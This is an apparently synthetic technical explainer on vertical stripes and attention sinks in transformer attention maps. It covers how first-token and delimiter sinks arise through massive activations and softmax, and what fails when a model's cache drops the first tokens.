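# Vertical stripes in the attention maps of language models, and what they have to do with following instructions

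## What a vertical stripe in an attention map is

A vertical stripe is a column of high values in an attention map, the table that shows how strongly each token of a text draws on every other token inside a language model. The stripe means that many successive positions put a large share of their attention on the same token. Stripes appear in practically every transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. The strongest fall on the first token of the input and on delimiters (full stops, separators, and the marks between speakers' turns).

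Those are odd places for attention to concentrate, since they carry almost no meaning. They are also close to text that carries a lot of it. A chatbot receives its standing instructions at the start of its input and has to follow them throughout, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of tokens. A bright column on the left edge of a map may not show that the model is keeping to its instructions, though it is easy to read it that way. Testing that reading requires some care about what an attention map records.

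### Tokens, heads and the attention formula

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector at each position rather than overwriting it, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

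The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work side by side, each with its own learned weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads in all. From the residual stream at each position a head computes three shorter vectors. The query is the vector with which a position scores other positions, the key is the vector on which other positions score it, and the value is what it passes on to them. To compare position $t$ with position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ and divides by the square root of their length $d$. The result is the attention logit. A function called softmax turns a row of logits into weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

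$$A_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_t=\sum_{i\le t}A_{t,i}\,v_i .$$

The weights in a row are all positive and sum to one, so a head must distribute its full unit of attention even if no key suits the query. The sums run only over positions up to $t$. This restriction, called the causal mask, lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens.

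Because of the causal mask, later tokens cannot change the keys and values of earlier ones. The model computes these once, stores them in the KV cache, and compares each new token's query in each head with the stored keys. A stripe therefore appears when one stored key scores high against many successive queries. The token behind a stripe can be called a globally attended key, a name that doesn't imply a reason for the attention.

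The input to a chat model usually begins with a start token, which doesn't represent a word. The developer's system prompt comes next and sets the model's role and rules. The user's messages and the model's replies then alternate, with special delimiter tokens marking where each turn begins and whose it is. Instruction tokens, which make up the directions the model must follow, can be in the system prompt or in a user message. The start token, one or two delimiters and the main instructions are therefore usually close together at the left edge of the map.

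### Stripes, slashes and scattered points

An attention map belongs to one head and one input. It has a row for each query and a column for each key, and the causal mask blanks out the triangle above the diagonal. Row $t$ shows how token $t$ divides its attention. The sum of its entries over a set of columns, such as those of the instruction tokens, is the attention mass that token $t$ gives to that set. A column shows how much attention one token gets from each later token. A stripe is a property of a column, so it differs from a model's attention to its instructions, which is the attention mass on the instruction tokens in the rows where the model writes its answer.

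Many maps also contain slashes, bright lines parallel to the diagonal, where every token attends to the token a fixed distance behind it. Unlike a stripe, which stays on one key, a slash moves to a new key at every step. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, averaged the weights along each such line and counted a head as slash-dominant if the average reached 0.1. They left out the first four positions, which attract so much attention that they would have obscured the diagonals. On 500 prompts cut to 6,000 tokens, they found slash-dominant heads at distances of zero to four tokens in all three open models they studied. The slashes survived when they replaced the prompts with random tokens. They attribute this to the queries and keys in these heads being almost identical from token to token before the model adds information about position, so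 that attention depends on distance rather than content. The models encode distance by rotating queries and keys through an angle that grows with position, a scheme known as rotary position embedding (RoPE).

Other maps show isolated bright points scattered over the triangle instead of lines or columns. These maps come from retrieval heads, which pick out a relevant passage from far back in the text. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scored every head for this ability in two of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, each with 30 billion parameters. Few heads scored high, and almost all of those were in the later half of the layers. The same heads scored high whatever the document, so the set of retrieval heads is fixed for each model, though the positions of the bright points depend on the text. An instruction that matters at one moment of an answer, such as a rule about how to write dates, could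 plausibly produce bright points like these and no stripe.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, derive all three shapes from one quantity, the similarity of successive queries. With RoPE, an attention logit (leaving out the scaling) is a sum over pairs of coordinates, or channels, each of which rotates at its own speed $\theta_m$:

$$a_{t,i}=\sum_m \|q_t^{(m)}\|\,\|k_i^{(m)}\|\cos\!\big(\phi_{t,i}^{(m)}+(i-t)\,\theta_m\big).$$

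Here $\phi_{t,i}^{(m)}$ is the angle between query and key in channel $m$ before rotation. Suppose that the query hardly changes from one token to the next and that a slowly rotating channel dominates the sum. Moving from $t$ to $t+1$ then barely changes any logit, so a key that scored high continues to score high, which produces a vertical line. If the keys are also nearly constant, a diagonal appears, and if the queries vary sharply between tokens, the bright points scatter. The argument explains well why a stripe persists once it exists, but it explains less about why the stripe is on the first token. For that, Yang and colleagues rely on earlier observations that the first key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

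### How strong is a stripe?

To compare stripes one needs a number. A natural choice for the strength of column $k$ in a text of $T$ tokens is its mean weight over the queries that can see it:

$$s_k=\frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{t=k}^{T}A_{t,k}.$$

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure. The denominator matters, as an example with eight tokens shows. In this example, a head spreads each query's attention evenly over the query's own token and every token before it.

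| Column | Queries that can see it | Sum of weights | Sum divided by 8 | Stripe strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 2.718 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Fourth | 5 | 0.885 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| Last | 1 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.125 |

Dividing every column by eight makes the first token appear to get 22 times as much attention as the last. Dividing each column by the number of queries that can attend to it lowers the ratio to 2.7. The ratio stays above one because early queries divide their attention among few keys, and the first query can attend only to itself. Some leftward bias therefore comes from the mask alone.

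The remaining bias affects the tokens of interest here. In a text of 1,000 tokens with the same even attention, the second column has a strength of 0.0065 and the column halfway along 0.0014. An instruction placed right after the start token would therefore score nearly five times as high as a sentence in the middle, even though the head's weights do not depend on content. Averaging both columns over the same late queries removes the bias in this example.

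But the mask cannot explain the stripes that people find. Under even attention, the first column's strength falls to 0.074 at 64 tokens and 0.0075 at 1,000, while measured values are often far higher.

Published measures of these stripes differ. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, divide every column total by the full length of the text. This gives the same number as above for the first column, which is the only one they go on to use, but it would understate any later stripe. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, counts a token as a sink if its column total exceeds the average column total by some large factor, for instance 1,000. Since every row sums to one, the average column total is always one, so with a factor of 1,000 no token can qualify in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

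The survey is about attention sinks. It counts a token as a sink only if the token receives high attention despite carrying little meaning. In language models, the documented sinks are initial tokens, delimiters and words with weak meaning. If a stripe appeared on an instruction token, that token would be a globally attended key but not a sink.

### The search for meaningful stripes in BERT

Researchers looked for stripes on meaningful words as early as 2019 in BERT, a Google model that processes a whole text at once to classify it or answer questions about it. BERT has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other, and the leftward bias of the toy example does not arise. Its input begins with a special classification token, CLS, and ends with a separator, SEP. If the input consists of two texts, another SEP goes between them.

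Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five types: vertical, diagonal, a mixture of the two, blocks, and a remainder with no fixed shape. Vertical maps made up 30% of the sample. The authors' hypothesis was that training BERT for a particular task would teach it to emphasise particular kinds of words, and that the emphasis would show as vertical stripes. So they measured the attention that nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects and negation words received from all the other tokens, head by head, and did the same for the special tokens. (They divided each column sum by the length of the text, which is the right denominator when there is no mask.)

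The hypothesis failed. Stripes belonged "predominantly, if not exclusively" to CLS and SEP. After training, some heads did pay more attention to nouns and direct objects, and on one question-answering task to negation words, but these weights were negligible next to those of the special tokens. This rules out strong stripes on meaningful words in BERT, but not faint ones. Faint stripes may still be useful to the model even beside much stronger ones, and the experiment had no way to detect this.

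*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found the same tokens by a different method, measuring BERT's attention on 1,000 passages of Wikipedia. Heads in early layers attended most to CLS, those in the middle layers to SEP, and those in the deepest layers to full stops and commas. In layers 6 to 10, SEP received more than half of all attention, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly.

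Clark and colleagues concluded that attention to SEP works as a "no-op", something a head does when its function does not apply. They also considered whether SEP collects a summary of the passage for other tokens to read, as delimiters near an instruction in a chat prompt might be thought to do. If it did, the heads would attend broadly over the passage when SEP is the query, but more than 90% of the attention from SEP went to SEP tokens. The no-op explanation fits a head that links direct objects to their verbs. In that head, most words other than nouns, for which the link makes no sense, attended to SEP.

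They also computed how much BERT's training loss would change with a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 on, the effect for SEP was very small, even though SEP received a very large share of the attention by then, which supported their interpretation. This method only tests small changes, so it does not show what would happen if the separators were removed.

### First-token stripes in models that write

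Chatbots are decoders, models that generate text from left to right under a causal mask, and in decoders the first token tends to receive most of the attention. This pattern was already visible in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (2019) showed many GPT-2 heads putting all their attention on the first word of a sentence, and suggested that this happens when the property a head tracks is absent from the text. Two months later, *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) reported that, across 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, the small version of GPT-2 sent 57% of its attention to the first token, and some heads sent over 97%. The paper called this "null attention" and removed it before analysing the rest.

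Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) later got similar results in *From Attention to Activation*. For every pair of a query and a head in GPT2-Medium, they checked which key got the most weight. It was the first token in 76% of the pairs, and that token received 52% of all attention. In Llama models, the first token got the most weight up to 98% of the time. They point out that under a causal mask, the first key is the only one that every query can attend to.

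Gu and colleagues counted heads instead, namely those in which the first column's strength exceeds 0.3. At 64 tokens, the length they recommend for fair comparison, that is four times what even attention would give. In GPT2-XL 77% of heads passed, in LLaMA2-7B 92% and in LLaMA3-8B 99%. With random tokens as input the shares fell somewhat, to between 70% and 91%, so most of these stripes need no meaningful text at all. (The three ways of counting answer different questions, and nobody should compare 52% of attention in one model with 99% of heads in another.)

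One of their comparisons shows that first-token stripes are present before a model learns to follow instructions. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches chat models to carry out requests, does not strengthen the stripes. After tuning, the share of heads with these stripes went from 99.0% to 98.9% in LLaMA3-8B, from 92.5% to 92.9% in LLaMA2-7B, and from 97.5% to 88.3% in Mistral-7B. A tuned model could still use the existing stripes for a new purpose.

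Newer models still have these stripes. In Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, Sok and colleagues found the strongest first-token stripes mostly in the deeper layers, though Llama-3.1 also has strong ones in its early layers. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), Lai, Xu and colleagues describe a design from the Chinese company MiniMax in which each query attends only to selected blocks of keys. They sampled eight heads in each of two layers, and all of them gave the first token a substantial share of their attention. In a smaller pilot model, they also gave each head an artificial outlet for surplus attention, but the first token still received a lot of attention in several heads. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports a similar result for DeepSeek-V4, which has such an outlet built in, and adds that punctuation can act as a local sink later in the text.

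A pattern that a paper calls a stripe may not be vertical. The MiniMax work's maps of selected blocks show a bright diagonal, a bright first column and a few "long-range stripes" that differ from one group of heads to the next. Lai and colleagues describe these stripes as relative positions, which would make them slashes rather than columns.

### What an automated search turns up

Nearly all the work so far began with a pattern that someone had noticed by eye. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, tried to find patterns automatically. They treated attention maps from StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, as pictures. They trained an image model on 72 million of these maps, hiding half of each picture for the model to fill in. They then used the trained model to encode between 79 and 211 million further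 maps for each StarCoder2 model, covering ten kinds of completion in Java files and one control with random tokens, and used an algorithm to group the results head by head.

The groups included the familiar vertical lines and diagonals, as well as maps that mix the two, which suggests that one head can do more than one job. They also included square structures that Katzy and colleagues had not seen described before. On random tokens, few clear patterns remained. This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that first-token stripes mostly survive random input. The difference may come from how the maps were drawn. Katzy and colleagues put all weights on a logarithmic scale so that a few bright tokens would not hide the rest, and this makes the first-token column that Gu and colleagues measured less prominent.

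The same scale makes faint columns easier to see. Katzy and colleagues, following earlier studies, interpret some of their vertical lines as attention to rare words or single letters. If they are right, meaningful tokens can also have stripes, of the weak kind that the BERT experiment could not rule out. They did not test this interpretation, and they say that their method identifies patterns without explaining them.

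They also tested whether the patterns predict the quality of the output. A classifier was given only the group each head's map fell into, and none of the text, and predicted whether StarCoder2 had completed the code correctly. It was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task, where chance would give 50%. So the shape of attention carries some information about success, but not very much.

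A vertical stripe shows where attention goes, but not what information, if any, the model gets from that position. The map displays only the attention weights $A_{t,i}$, whereas a head adds each weight multiplied by a value vector to the residual stream. A column of 0.9 weights looks equally bright whether the value vector is close to zero, so that the position contributes almost nothing, or of ordinary size, so that it makes a similar contribution to every later token.

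## How the first token and delimiters come to attract attention

A stripe forms on the first token only if its key scores high against almost every later query, whatever the text is about. In most current models this starts with a massive activation, an extreme value in a few coordinates of a token's residual stream, often hundreds or thousands of times the usual size. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) followed these values block by block through open Llama and Qwen models, from where they arise to the attention sinks they support.

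### The fixed path of the first token

The causal mask leaves the first token nothing to attend to except itself. Its attention weight is exactly 1 in every head, so its query and key make no difference, and each head simply returns the token's own value. Summed over the heads $h$, the output of the attention part is

$$\sum_h W_O^{(h)}\,W_V^{(h)}\,\tilde h_1 ,$$

where $\tilde h_1$ is the first token's vector after normalisation, $W_V^{(h)}$ turns it into a value and $W_O^{(h)}$ writes the result back to the residual stream. At any other position the output is a mixture that depends on the preceding text. At the first position it is the same linear map in every prompt.

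The first token's vector therefore depends only on the token itself. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, checked this in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B with eight prompts that shared a start token. The vector at the first position was identical across the prompts at every layer they measured. So a system prompt that comes after the start token does not affect the start token's key or value.

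Sun and colleagues found that the linear map turns almost any first token towards one particular direction $s$, to which an early feed-forward block responds very strongly. A feed-forward block in these models computes

$$F(\tilde h)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde h\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and SiLU is a smooth function that returns large positive inputs almost unchanged. For the tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU does little, so the block multiplies two linear functions of the same input. Each output coordinate is then a quadratic function of $\tilde h$. In a handful of coordinates $k$ a single direction dominates this function, which leaves

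$$F(\tilde h)_k\;\approx\;\lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2\;=\;\lambda_k\,d\,\cos^2(s,\tilde h).$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates in the vector (4,096 in Llama 2 7B) and $\lambda_k$ is a fixed gain. By this formula, a vector that points along $s$ produces an output of $4096\,\lambda_k$, while a vector in a random direction produces $\lambda_k$ on average. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they all become extreme together, in ratios set by their gains.

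In Llama 2 7B the amplification happens in the second of 32 layers, and in Qwen3-8B in the seventh of 36. The massive activation then persists because each later layer adds to the residual stream, and these additions are two or three orders of magnitude smaller in the affected coordinates. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks add values of the opposite sign and cancel it. Ruscio and colleagues' measurements in Llama-3.2-3B show a similar pattern. The length of the first token's vector is 1.1 at the input, 594 by layer 5, 595 at layer 20, and 248 at the last layer. In Mistral-7B the length rises to 265 and does not fall again.

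Sun and colleagues also put each vocabulary token in the first position in seven models. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations there, but rarely at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts that hardly occur in the training data, whose input vectors were still close to their random starting values.

### From a huge vector to a constant key

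The attention heads never receive the massive values at full size. Before each block, a step called RMSNorm rescales the vector to a fixed length:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

An example with four coordinates, where $\sqrt d=2$, shows what this does to a vector with two extreme values.

| Token | Before RMSNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| First token | (800, 600, 3, −2) | (1.600, 1.200, 0.006, −0.004) |
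| Full stop | (400, 300, −1, 5) | (1.600, 1.200, −0.004, 0.020) |
| Ordinary word | (2, −1, 2, 4) | (0.8, −0.4, 0.8, 1.6) |

The rescaling removes the extreme magnitudes, since no value can exceed 2 afterwards. Because two coordinates are so much larger than the rest, the others fall almost to zero. The ratio between the two large coordinates is the same in both tokens, so the vectors for the full stop and the first token become nearly equal, although they began with different contents and one was twice as long as the other.

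The key inherits this. If $C$ is the set of coordinates with massive activations and $w_i$ is the row of the key matrix that belongs to coordinate $i$, then

$$k\;\approx\;\sum_{i\in C}\tilde h_i\,w_i .$$

In the example, both tokens get the key $1.6\,w_1+1.2\,w_2$. Sun and colleagues found that such keys typically lie in one or two of the 128 dimensions in a Llama head, and that they hardly change from prompt to prompt.

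A constant key makes a stripe only in heads whose queries match it. Gu and colleagues measured this match in LLaMA3-8B by splitting the dot product into lengths and an angle, $q\cdot k=\|q\|\,\|k\|\cos(q,k)$. The first token's key is much shorter than other keys, which should lower its score, but its angle to the queries is so small that its score is far higher than any other. Sun and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from plots in which the queries of sink heads lie closer to the sink keys than to the rest, while in other heads the two distances are about equal. They made the plots with t-SNE, which distorts distances when it projects vectors into two dimensions, so Gu and colleagues' cosines are the better evidence.

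The sink also depends on one key differing from the others. When Gu and colleagues fed models a single token repeated 64 times, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell to zero in the LLaMA and Mistral models. These models use RoPE, so identical tokens produce identical vectors at every position, because attention averages values that are all equal. All 64 tokens then carry massive activations, and attention spreads across them. GPT2-XL, which adds a different learned vector at each position, kept its first-token sink in 62% of heads.

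### Queries that stay near the key

Besides a constant key, a lasting stripe needs similar successive queries and a slowly rotating RoPE channel that dominates the score, which is the condition Yang and colleagues give for vertical lines. With the usual base of 10,000 and 128 dimensions per head, the fastest channel turns by one radian per token, so its contribution to a well-aligned key's score becomes negative after two tokens. The slowest turns by about 0.00012 radians per token, and after 1,000 tokens it still contributes 99% of what it did at the start. A key that matches the queries in slow channels can therefore score high across a whole document.

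Yang and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that a large change in the query causes a large change in some logit unless the query changes only at right angles to every key. They present similar queries as necessary for a predictable pattern, and found that heads with similar queries are common but not universal. A stripe at the first token, however, doesn't require queries to be similar overall. The first token's logit stays high as long as the query keeps its component along the first key, however much it changes in other directions. This would also explain why most first-token stripes persist in random text, where successive queries presumably have less in common.

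### Why full stops and newlines follow

The mask forces the first token to attend only to itself, but a full stop in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it. According to Sun and colleagues, the full stop still attends mostly to itself. RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, and the input vectors of delimiters are nearly parallel to the vector of these scales. They are therefore unusually long after normalisation, which leads heads in the earliest layers to give most of their weight to the delimiter's own position. When a token attends almost only to itself, it goes through the same fixed linear map as the first token. The map turns it towards $s$, the feed-forward block amplifies it, and normalisation gives it nearly the same key as the first token.

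Sun and colleagues base their case for delimiters on observation rather than intervention, but another group's experiment supports the central step. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that this group blocked a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything earlier, and the token became a sink. Raising the variance of a token's attention output had the same effect, but scaling up its vector did not.

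Unlike the start token, a delimiter after an instruction could in principle carry information about that instruction. But once the delimiter has a massive activation, normalisation suppresses most of what distinguishes it from other delimiters. A stripe on it in the middle layers therefore isn't evidence that heads are attending to the instruction.

### What the sink can do without

Sun and colleagues tested which links in this chain matter by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and changing one part of the design at a time. Their sink ratio is the share of heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average. Gu and colleagues use the same threshold but count only the first token. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

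| Design | Sink ratio | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 128 dimensions per head | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 8 dimensions per head | 4.1% | 291 | 11.3 |
| Extra RMSNorm after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, with input RMSNorm for queries and keys only | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| A bounded function (DynamicTanh) in place of RMSNorm | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Linear feed-forward blocks | 58.9% | 688 | 12.5 |
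| Attention blocks only | 73.9% | 637 | 10.8 |

The three changes to normalisation reduce the largest activation by 86% to 98%, but the sinks remain. So current models usually build sinks through massive activations, but sinks can form without them. In the DynamicTanh model, the first token still received the attention through some other mechanism, which Sun and colleagues did not identify. Sinks also form without the quadratic amplifier. With linear blocks or attention alone, the extreme values build up gradually over several layers, and the sink ratio is higher than in the standard design.

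Head size matters far more. The sink ratio was 4.1% with 8 dimensions per head, 9.8% with 16, 27.9% with 32, 37.7% with 64 and 46.0% with 128. Because larger heads can also increase the model's total attention capacity, Sun and colleagues ran a comparison with that total held fixed. The ratio still rose, from 11.0% with 512 heads of 8 dimensions to 52.1% with 16 heads of 256. This fits the geometric account, in which a head needs enough dimensions to keep the sink key apart from the other keys.

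Beyond a certain size, larger activations bring no further benefit. Training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) more than tripled the largest activation, to 12,275, but the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. This fits the worked example, because values of 800 and 600 give the same normalised vector as 400 and 300.

They also found that the sink ratio dropped to 13.0% when they computed the training loss only at positions beyond 1,024, and to 1.2% with a cut-off of 2,048. They conclude that sinks arise mainly to help with short contexts, but these models may well have sinks in longer texts, at the positions they were trained to predict. The researchers measured the ratio on texts of 64 tokens, and training had never required the models to predict anything at such early positions.

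### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues trained much smaller models, with about 60 million parameters apart from the input and output layers, to see when sinks arise. First-token sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into a run of 20,000, and by the end 18.2% of heads had one. A lower learning rate made the sinks appear later and stay weaker. Cutting the 5 billion training tokens far enough, while keeping the number of steps the same, eliminated them. Moderate weight decay encouraged sinks (41.1% of heads at a setting of 0.5, against 15.2% with none), but a setting of 5 ruined both the model and its sinks. Sinks appeared regardless of the type of position encoding, even in models with none.

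The sink strongly favours the first position by default, but the training data can move it. Replacing the first token of every training text with a random one raised the share of heads with a first-token sink to 27.0%. Randomising the first two tokens moved most of the sinks to the second position, and putting a fixed token in the second or third position moved the sink there.

Softmax is at least part of the cause. Gu and colleagues replaced it with sigmoid attention, in which each weight depends only on its own query and key, and the weights in a row need not sum to one. The share of heads with a sink fell to 0.4%. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one, the share went back up to 30.2%. In models with a billion parameters, switching from softmax to unnormalised sigmoid cut the share from 45.1% to 2.5% and removed the massive activations, while validation loss rose slightly,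 from 3.07 to 3.10.

Another of their designs kept softmax and gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The extra key became the sink in 73% of heads, and no head still had a sink on the first token. The model's predictions were as good as before. When the extra key's value was instead fixed at a large vector, the sink returned to the first token. Heads under softmax apparently need some key that can take surplus attention without disturbing the output, and the first token fills this role when no better key is available.

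A learned outlet doesn't always fully replace the first token as the sink. In Lai and colleagues' pilot model, the first token remained a sink mainly in heads where the outlet received little attention, and they left the outlet out of their final design. Their outlet followed OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which add a single learned number to each head's softmax. That number is the same for every query, while the score of Gu and colleagues' extra key can vary with the query, which may explain the difference.

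### Why the values grow so large

Normalisation discards the length of a vector, so it is puzzling that training should make some vectors hundreds of times longer than others. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the gradients, the signals that tell each part of a network how to change in order to reduce the loss. Let $g_t$ be the gradient at a head's output for token $t$. The gradient that reaches the value of token $s$ is then

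$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal L=\sum_{t\ge s}A_{t,s}\,g_t .$$

The weights in this sum are the entries of column $s$ of the attention map, so a token with a vertical stripe also accumulates gradients from the whole text. In models with 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters, Chen and Yao found a sharp peak in the value gradients at the first token and a smaller one in the key gradients. The first token's query receives no gradient, since the token's attention weight on itself is 1 whatever the query is.

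During backpropagation, RMSNorm shrinks the gradient passing back to the residual stream roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the vector it normalizes. Chen and Yao propose that the model develops massive activations in response to the gradient that accumulates at the first token, because a longer vector there keeps that gradient from disturbing earlier layers.

They tested the idea with a change called V-scale, which multiplies every value vector $v$ by $\|v\|^2/(\|v\|^2+C)$, where $C$ is a learned constant for each head. Long value vectors pass almost unchanged, while short ones, such as those of sink tokens, shrink further, as do their gradients. As the proposal predicts, models trained with V-scale had clearly smaller activations on the first token, while their sinks were as strong as before and slightly stronger in some layers. However, the models were tiny, and V-scale also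 changes the forward computation a little, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of the gradients.

Peng and colleagues derive a different benefit from the same property of RMSNorm. A training update of a given size rotates a long vector less than a short one, so a massive activation keeps the sink key pointing the same way while the rest of the model changes. Both effects could occur at once.

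The gradient account is compatible with Sun and colleagues' explanation. In a finished model, the massive activation produces the key that attracts attention. During training, the attention that a token already receives pushes its activation to grow. However, one of their results fits the gradient account badly. In the model with no training loss before position 1,024, the sink ratio was only 13.0%, but the largest activation reached 38,470, ten times the standard value. Fewer sinks should have put less pressure on the activation to grow. The conflict would disappear if the 64-token test missed sinks that this model has in longer texts.

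### Position or token identity?

In many models the first position always holds the same start token, so the sink could depend on the position or on the token. The simplest test is to remove the start token and count how many heads still have a sink on whatever token comes first. Peng and colleagues did this with released models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes the same test on models trained for the purpose.

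| Model | Heads with a sink, start token present | Start token removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all layers | 93.7% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, third layer onwards | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 1.9% |
| Trained with a start token always first | 90.8% | 0.05% |
| Trained without a start token | 65.1% | 65.2% |

Llama needs the start token only in its first two layers, after which the position is enough. Mistral depends on the token. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, which limits each token to a fixed number of recent ones and so hides the start token from most of a long text. Two results cast doubt on this explanation. Gu and colleagues trained small models with a sliding window and no special start token, and these still formed a sink on the first token if the window was large enough. The purpose-built model in the fourth row had ordinary causal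 attention, yet it behaved just like Mistral, and its loss also jumped from 2.69 to 7.56 without the start token. A model whose first token is always the same may never need to learn to use position instead.

Peng and colleagues also describe how Llama detects the first position without a start token. Value vectors share a common component but otherwise point in different directions, so averaging many of them cancels much of what they don't share. The first token attends only to itself, so nothing cancels and its attention output stays long. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the output has a length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.73 four tokens later and 0.59 after 64 tokens. The feed-forward blocks of the first two layers turn this small difference into a long vector with a fixed direction. Sun and colleagues emphasise direction and Peng and colleagues emphasise length, but the two accounts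 are compatible, because adding a longer attention output to the residual stream changes the direction of the sum more.

GPT-2 produces a first-token sink through a different circuit. It adds a learned position vector to each token at the input, and its queries include a learned constant, the query bias. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the first feed-forward block turns the first position vector into massive activations in exactly the coordinates where the query bias, passed through the key matrix, is largest. Every query includes this bias, so every token's score for the first position rises by the same large amount.

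They tested this in GPT-2 on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, measuring the average attention that tokens in the second half gave to the first position. In the intact model it was 0.563. Giving the first token the second token's position vector cut it to 0.017, while erasing the first token's own content left it at 0.561, so the attention depends on the first token's position rather than its content. Removing the query bias reduced it to 0.251. Zeroing the three columns of the key matrix that read the massive activations reduced it to 0.367, while zeroing three random columns changed nothing. Llama models have neither a query bias nor position vectors of this kind, so a remedy that works on GPT-2's circuit may not work on theirs.

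Ruscio and colleagues argue the opposite, that the sink depends on the token rather than its position. They moved the start token to position 8, counting from zero, and the sink moved with it. The head that attended to it most gave it 0.92 of its attention in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.94 in Mistral-7B. This shows that a start token can become a sink away from the first position. The first position may still have a pull of its own, since at least one head in Llama gave 0.59 of its attention to the ordinary token there.

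Ruscio and colleagues also report that putting a random uncommon word first reduces the sink to less than 0.05 in Llama-3.2-1B. This is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' finding of sinks in 79% of the same model's heads with the start token removed, or with Sun and colleagues' search through the vocabulary. The choice of layer may explain the discrepancy. Even in unaltered Mistral-7B, Ruscio and colleagues' figure for the first position is only 0.27, while Peng and colleagues count 87% of its heads above 0.3.

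## What the model gains from attending to the first token

A head's softmax weights must sum to one, so it has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add. The main explanation of the first-token stripe is that such a head attends where doing so affects its output least. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head that gives this token 95% of its attention adds very little to the residual stream. Clark and colleagues had proposed that BERT's heads attend to separator tokens as the same kind of no-op.

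### What breaks without the first tokens

The idea became well known when a way of saving memory failed. A chatbot that runs for days can't store every key and value, and the obvious solution is to keep only the most recent ones. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, which made the predictions worthless, but 5.40 with the latest 1,020 tokens plus the first four tokens of the book.

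The softmax formula explains the collapse. Suppose a head gives the first token 80% of its attention and spreads the other 20% over the rest of the text. If the first key disappears, the remaining weights must sum to one, so each becomes five times larger. The first token's value vector was close to zero, so the head's output also becomes about five times as long. This happens simultaneously in every head that relied on the sink.

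Removing the first tokens hurt some models much more than others. Perplexity rose to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B and 460 in MPT-7B, but only to 17.9 in Falcon-7B and 21.6 in Pythia-12B. Keeping one first token brought perplexity nearly back to normal in MPT, Falcon and Pythia. Llama-2-7B improved further with more tokens, from 11.9 with one to 9.6 with four. Xiao and colleagues suspect that Llama benefited from the extra tokens because most of its training texts began with a random token, so it learned to use several early positions.

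They also replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity was 5.60, almost as good as with the originals. They concluded that the tokens' position matters rather than their meaning. Line breaks are not a neutral choice, since they can become sinks anywhere in a text. But Sun and colleagues showed that nearly every token in the vocabulary develops a massive activation in the first position, so the conclusion probably holds for other tokens too.

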